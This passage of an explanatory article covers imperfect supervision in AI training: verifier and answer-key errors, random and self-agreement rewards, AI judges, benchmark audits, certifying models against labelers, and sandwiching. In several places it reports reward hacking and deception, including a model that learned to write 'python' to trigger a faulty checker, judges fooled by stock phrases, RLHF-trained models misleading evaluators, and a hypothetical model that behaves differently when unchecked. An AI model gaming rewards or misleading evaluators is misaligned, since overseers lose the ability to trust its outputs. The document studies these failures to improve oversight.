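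| Checker | Measured errors |
|---|---|
| Answer keys in math | Almost never accept wrong answers, but reject 7% to 14% of right ones |
| Answer keys in general science | Reject 42% to 65% of right answers |
| Software tests | An attacker found a wrong solution that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks |
| An AI judge (Llama-3-70B) | Accepted wrong answers 80.6% of the time when given single symbols or stock opening phrases |

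Answer keys often reject correct answers because of their format, such as "1/2" instead of "0.5". With formal proofs, the usual weak point is translating the problem into a formal statement. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

Suppose a checker randomly accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. These errors weaken the reward, but it still favors right answers as long as J = 1 − a − b is positive. In one experiment, rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, which gave a J of 0.2. A Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will work.

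A checker's errors do much more harm when the model can trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment, accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker but 0.6% with one that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on every second training step prevented this kind of collapse, but the model kept writing "python".

### Patients' reports instead of experts' readings

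Patients' reports can contain information that experts' labels leave out. Radiologists grade arthritis in knee X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation was that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

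Researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported, then applied it to 1,295 new patients. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades. The X-rays therefore showed signs of much of the pain that the grades had left unexplained.

The comparison favors the network, because it was trained to predict pain and the radiologists were grading arthritis. But its only input was the X-rays, and it predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups too, so it wasn't just inferring a patient's race. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. When the researchers removed all Black patients from it, the network explained about half as much of the racial gap in pain as one trained on an equally large but diverse set.

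Pain reports have errors too, since two people may describe the same pain differently. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. The researchers couldn't test whether patients would do better if doctors used the network's predictions to choose treatments.

Later outcomes, such as whether surgery worked, avoid some of the problems with reports, but they are often missing, and not at random. If surgeons operate only on patients with high grades, nobody finds out how the others would have done after surgery. A model trained on the recorded outcomes would have no examples of patients whose grades may have been too low.

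### When random rewards raise the score

A rising score in RLVR doesn't always mean that the reward taught the model anything. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

One proposed cause is clipping, a rule that keeps training steps small. Clipping stops pushing a word's probability up or down once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can still reach the lower limit of 0.72. Random pushes up and down therefore don't quite cancel, and words that the model already tends to write become more likely. Accuracy can rise if the model's existing habits are good, and this model's habits included working through problems in the style of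 computer code.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the test. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problems this way.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorization. Uninformative rewards made a contaminated model better at predicting the answers to test problems but worse at predicting the problems themselves.

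Memorization may not be the whole explanation, though. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that random rewards can help even on problems a model hasn't seen, because they reinforce few wrong answers if the model is already right most of the time.

More recent experiments suggest that the starting model matters in other ways too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated math problems and two saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The later version had trained on slightly more data, from a more carefully chosen mixture. Both versions then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, so any difference in their gains must have come from the models. When the earlier version had written the responses, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, while the later version's rose by 4.5.

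In the later version's best run, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Mao and colleagues take such results as evidence that a model has abilities it doesn't yet use. That seems right, but the best run is a poor guide to what a developer could expect from random rewards. Identifying that run requires checking all 16 runs against correct answers, which uses the information that the random rewards left out.

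A developer who wants to know what a model learned from a reward can train another copy with random rewards and compare the two. This works best on problems written after the model finished pretraining, with several training runs for each type of reward.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Without an answer key, developers can have a model answer each question many times and reward the answers that match its most common one. This can work surprisingly well at first. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case in which the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions when training began, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most of the model's wrong answers differed from one another, so even when the most common answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly received a reward of zero.

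This protection disappears as the model becomes more consistent, because its wrong answers start to match. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the reward itself kept rising. Human labelers who share a mistake cause the same failure, except that here training creates the agreement.

A limited number of outside checks can prevent this. In one study, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. Another method accepted a majority answer only if it came with a formal proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with correct rewards.

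### Experts, more time and AI assistance

When answers can't be checked, better labelers may be the only source of new information. In Anthropic's experiments with Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 production-grade human labels was more accurate on average than one trained on ICM's labels. On two especially hard sets of comparisons, the model trained on these human labels was right 66% of the time, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. It seems to have learned something from the labels that the pretrained model couldn't work out alone.

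More time helps if it lets labelers find evidence they would otherwise miss, for example by reading a whole article or running a program on difficult inputs. It may not help when the evidence is unclear. In TASTE, discussion barely changed how often the researchers agreed. Expertise also has limits, because more radiologists using the same arthritis scale would still have missed what the scale leaves out.

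AI judges are cheaper than experts, but they need to be quite accurate. *Checking the Checkers* describes a comparison in which training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left the model worse than when it started, while training with judges that were 92% accurate or more improved it. Giving a judge more information can raise its accuracy. When an AI detector looked for cheating by coding agents, comparing ten attempts side by side raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63.

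A better judge can't make up for bad criteria. In one experiment, judges scored a model's medical answers against a list of criteria during training. A weak judge awarded more and more undeserved points as training went on, and a strong judge didn't. But when other judges compared answers without the list, they still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the list well, but the list left out things that make an answer good.

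AI can also help labelers judge answers. A model might write a critique that points to possible flaws, or two models might debate, each defending a different answer. Labelers can then check specific claims instead of searching for every flaw themselves. A single model's argument can still mislead them, as it did when evaluators approved more wrong answers from models trained with RLHF. Debate is supposed to reduce this risk because the opposing model can point out false claims, but the labeler still has to recognize which side is right.

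Assistance can also make labelers share the assistant's mistakes. Suppose people working alone are right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, and an AI assistant is right 90% of the time. If everyone follows the assistant, the labels change like this:

| | Working alone | Following the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one labeler | 75% | 90% |
| Agreement between two labelers | 62.5% | 100% |
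| Accuracy of a majority of nine | 95% | 90% |

The group becomes less accurate even though each labeler becomes more accurate. A developer who looked only at agreement would see a large improvement. A model trained on the assisted labels could also learn the assistant's mistakes.

The result is different if labelers often notice when the assistant is wrong. Suppose they always accept its correct answers, and each independently catches 70% of its mistakes. One labeler is then right on 97% of examples, and a majority of nine on 99%. If each catches only 30% of its mistakes, one labeler is right on 93% of examples, but a majority of nine on only 91%, because most of the group usually misses the mistake.

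Developers can include examples they know the assistant gets wrong and measure how often labelers catch the mistakes. They can also ask labelers to record an answer before seeing the assistant's, so that they have an independent judgement to compare. An assistant from a different company may help less, because the strongest models already make many of the same mistakes.

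## How can anyone tell that a model is better than its labelers?

Showing that a model is better than its labelers requires either evidence from outside the labels or an added assumption about the labelers' errors. Grading the model against more labels from the same people isn't enough, because this test counts a correct answer as wrong wherever those people share a mistake.

### A certificate based on agreement

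In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use assumptions instead of known correct answers to calculate the highest accuracy the average labeler could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the assumptions hold and the model's minimum is above the average labeler's maximum, the model is better than the average labeler.

The labelers' maximum comes from their agreement. Two labelers who are both right always agree, so their agreement is at least the chance that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that one labeler being right never makes another less likely to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. For labelers with the same accuracy a, this means

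a² ≤ agreement, so a ≤ √agreement.

Labelers who agree 73% of the time can be right at most 85% of the time. If their accuracies differ, the strict version of this limit uses the average agreement over all pairs, including each labeler paired with themselves. These self-pairs always agree, so they raise the limit. An approximate version leaves them out, but it can be too low. For example, if one labeler is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on 50% of examples. The approximate limit is then 71%, although their average accuracy is 75%.

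A model's agreement with a reference label, usually a majority vote, can be a lower bound on its true accuracy. When the reference is wrong, the model loses a point for a right answer and gains one for repeating the mistake. If it is right more often than it repeats the mistake in these cases, it loses more points than it gains, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score.

The main example is SNLI, whose test set has 10,000 sentence pairs with five labels each. The labelers' agreement limits their average accuracy to 87.9% by the approximate bound and 90.4% by the strict one. A model called SemBERT matched the reference labels 91.9% of the time. To allow for sampling error, the method adds a margin to the labelers' agreement and subtracts another from the model's score. With margins of 0.02 and 0.029, the two limits meet:

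√(0.879² + 0.02) ≈ 0.890 and 0.919 − 0.029 = 0.890.

With N examples, the chance that sampling error is larger than a margin t is at most e^(−2Nt²). This limit is 0.03% for the first margin and far less for the second, so the confidence that SemBERT beats the average labeler is 99.97%. Choosing the best margins raises the confidence to 99.99%. These figures use the approximate bound, and the same formula gives a confidence of only about 70% with the strict one.

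Shared error can make the certificate completely wrong. Recall the test of 100 questions on which everyone answers 80 correctly and 90% of labelers get each of the other 20 wrong. If the reference is the majority of five labelers, the strict method gives these results:

| | Calculated limit on accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average labeler | At most 98.5% | 82% |
| Model that copies the most popular answer | At least 99.8% | 80% |
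| Model that is always right | At least 80.2% | 100% |

With enough questions like these, the method would certify the copying model, which is slightly worse than the average labeler, but not the perfect model. The assumption about labelers holds here, but the assumption about the model fails because the copying model repeats nearly every mistake in the reference.

Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 colored shapes, where ten crowd workers chose the most common color or shape. Both assumptions held, but the models had learned to detect objects in computer-generated pictures, not to predict the workers' answers, so they had little chance to learn the workers' mistakes. The researchers recommend collecting some correct answers to check the assumptions on a new task. Only examples where the reference is wrong can test the assumption about the model, so many answers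 may need checking. If 5% of reference labels are wrong, 200 verified answers will include only about ten such examples.

### Judging the disagreements again

It is more direct to find the examples where the model and the label differ and have someone decide which is right. Where the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the comparison:

model's accuracy − labels' accuracy = d × (m − h).

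We can compare a model's accuracy with that of its labels by checking only the examples on which the two differ. If they differ on 10% of examples, and on those the model is right 60% of the time and the label 30%, then the model is 3 percentage points more accurate overall (10% × (60% − 30%)). This doesn't show how accurate either one is, because both may be wrong on examples where they agree.

The new judges shouldn't know which answer came from the model, or they may favor one side. They also need more time, expertise or evidence than the original labelers had. Otherwise they may repeat the labelers' mistakes and mark the model's correct answers wrong.

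A blind check found a systematic error in the first labels of *TamilEOT*, a Tamil speech dataset. The labels came from a rule for deciding whether a speaker had finished. One person listened to 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9% of the rule's "finished" labels but only 44.4% of its "unfinished" ones. The rule had treated any pause inside a transcript segment as unfinished, so its labels depended on where the transcriber had started a new line.

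The project replaced these labels with labels from an audio model that agreed with the listener on 97.5% of the clips. The 97.1% ceiling comes from the same listening test. The new labels were right on 99.3% of clips where the other speaker's behavior and the transcript pointed to the same answer, and on 93.5% of the rest.

The listener made mistakes too. All seven audio models contradicted three of the listener's labels, and a second listen showed that the models were right. Correcting those labels raised each model's agreement with the listener by about 1.5 points. But rechecking a label because every model disagrees with it can only raise the models' scores. As with disputes between labelers, an audit should also recheck a random sample of the examples on which everyone agrees.

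### Wrong answers in well-known tests

Audits have found similar errors in the answer keys of major benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an audit by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 of the questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key listed a different one. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models were right in 61 of them.

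However, this method missed 51 of the 85 wrong answer keys that an earlier expert review had corrected. On those 51, at least one of the 12 models gave the official wrong answer or chose a different answer from the rest.

Models can also be wrong when they all disagree with the answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images. When two of them contradicted the key, they chose the same answer 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. Wrong keys could explain some of this overlap, but models also share mistakes. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The checks found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one of them.

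Models can learn the same mistake from the same published source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions whose answers had changed when an official text was corrected. On three questions, all five gave the old answer. One was whether a safety test for plastics that touch food is mandatory. The corrected EU regulation requires the test, but all five models answered that it wasn't mandatory. An audit that relied on these models would have marked the correct answer as an error.

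Questions that every model fails are still a good place to look for problems with a test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs with ten people's answers to each. For 13% of all the questions, at most three of the ten people had given the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, the share was 53%. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may therefore come from problems with the test.

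Many of these problems are not simply wrong answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys for 612 medical questions without seeing other models' answers. It flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, and none of 60 that they had all solved. The second result is only weak evidence that those 60 keys are correct, because Claude would have accepted a wrong key if it shared the twelve models' mistake.

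A second review upheld 60 of the auditor's flags on questions where the four leading models disagreed. Only six of these questions had a wrong or outdated answer key. Another 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible, and 39 were ambiguous or flawed. A model's answer to an ambiguous question is poor evidence about whether the model is better than the people who wrote the key. Removing every flagged question raised each model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed their ranking.

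Experts' answers need checking too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians and run by the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected version addressed errors in 42%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, leaving 338.

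Humanity's Last Exam has also had a major revision. The original contained 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, according to Epoch AI. Its makers then cleaned and refined the questions with help from research communities to produce HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that its scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, because it tested only the text questions from the original, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. A higher score on the new version therefore doesn't show how many of a model's earlier mistakes were errors in the answer key. To measure that, researchers would need to grade the same answers with both the old and new answer keys.

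Revising a benchmark can even add errors. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four answer choices to ten, using a language model to write the new ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a question where this process left the answer key listing 198.7 meters, although the correct answer was 209.1 meters.

### Checking whether answers contradict each other

Some errors are visible even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a model answers each yes-or-no question twice, in two wordings that mean the same thing. Let c be the share of questions on which it contradicts itself, and w the share on which it gives the same wrong answer both times. Exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so

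error rate = c/2 + w.

A consistency check measures c but not w. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models judged what an automatic verifier could check. Rewording the question changed the answers of Opus, an Anthropic model, in 28% of borderline cases and 6% of clear ones. If the borderline cases have correct answers and the rewording kept their meaning, at least 14% of Opus's answers to them were wrong.

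Repeating and varying questions reveals more of these errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to get every repeat and variation of a question right.

Errors that persist when a question is presented differently can be common. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each of 1,700 questions to twelve models in eight ways. The models gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions, depending on the model.

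Researchers could give labelers the same test, since people also contradict themselves. If c/2 for the model is higher than the labelers' known error rate, the model can't be more accurate than they are. A low c doesn't show that the model is better, because w could still be high.

Showing a model evidence against its answer can expose a few more errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight attempts had all produced the same answer. On three sets of questions, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on a fourth, the hardest, 79% were. When the researchers added counter-evidence to the prompt for the first three sets, the models changed 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of their correct ones. A change of answer is therefore a sign that the original may be wrong, but the models kept most of their wrong answers. Telling the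 models to play devil's advocate, without giving them new evidence, changed none of 746 answers.

### Letting non-experts supervise when experts know the answer

Researchers can also test supervision on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. Non-experts supply the labels or feedback, and the experts' answers stay hidden until the final test. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability starts out between the non-experts' and the experts'.

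Suppose each non-expert is right on 65% of a set of medical questions, and their majority is right on 75%. If a model trained on their labels also scores 75%, it may have only averaged out their random errors. If it scores 85%, it must have corrected some of the majority's mistakes. The most informative questions are the 25% that the majority gets wrong, because they show whether the model gives the experts' answer or repeats the popular one. Xu and colleagues' certificate relies on an assumption about the model, which these questions also test.

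This method can reveal mistakes that non-experts share, but not ones that the experts share with them. It works badly when experts have no settled answer, as with the research proposals in TASTE. The non-experts' difficulties may also be artificial. Someone with three minutes to check an article will make different mistakes from a scientist who has studied a problem for years and still misunderstands it.

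### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Some of these questions will have answers later. Developers can record what a model and its labelers predict about an experiment or an election, and score both once the result is known. A proof can settle a mathematical question sooner if a proof checker can verify it.

For other questions, developers have to rely on the model's performance on questions with known answers. This assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody can check it. The human simulator in the vault example would break that assumption because it reports what people would believe, but it would still pass any test limited to questions that people can judge.

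Sandwiching can partly test whether a model is better than its labelers. Developers train a model on questions that non-experts judge well, then test it on questions that only experts can answer. If the model's accuracy falls toward the non-experts' as the questions get harder for non-experts, developers have little reason to trust it on questions that experts can't answer either. If its accuracy holds up, that is encouraging, but the test doesn't cover mistakes that the experts share.
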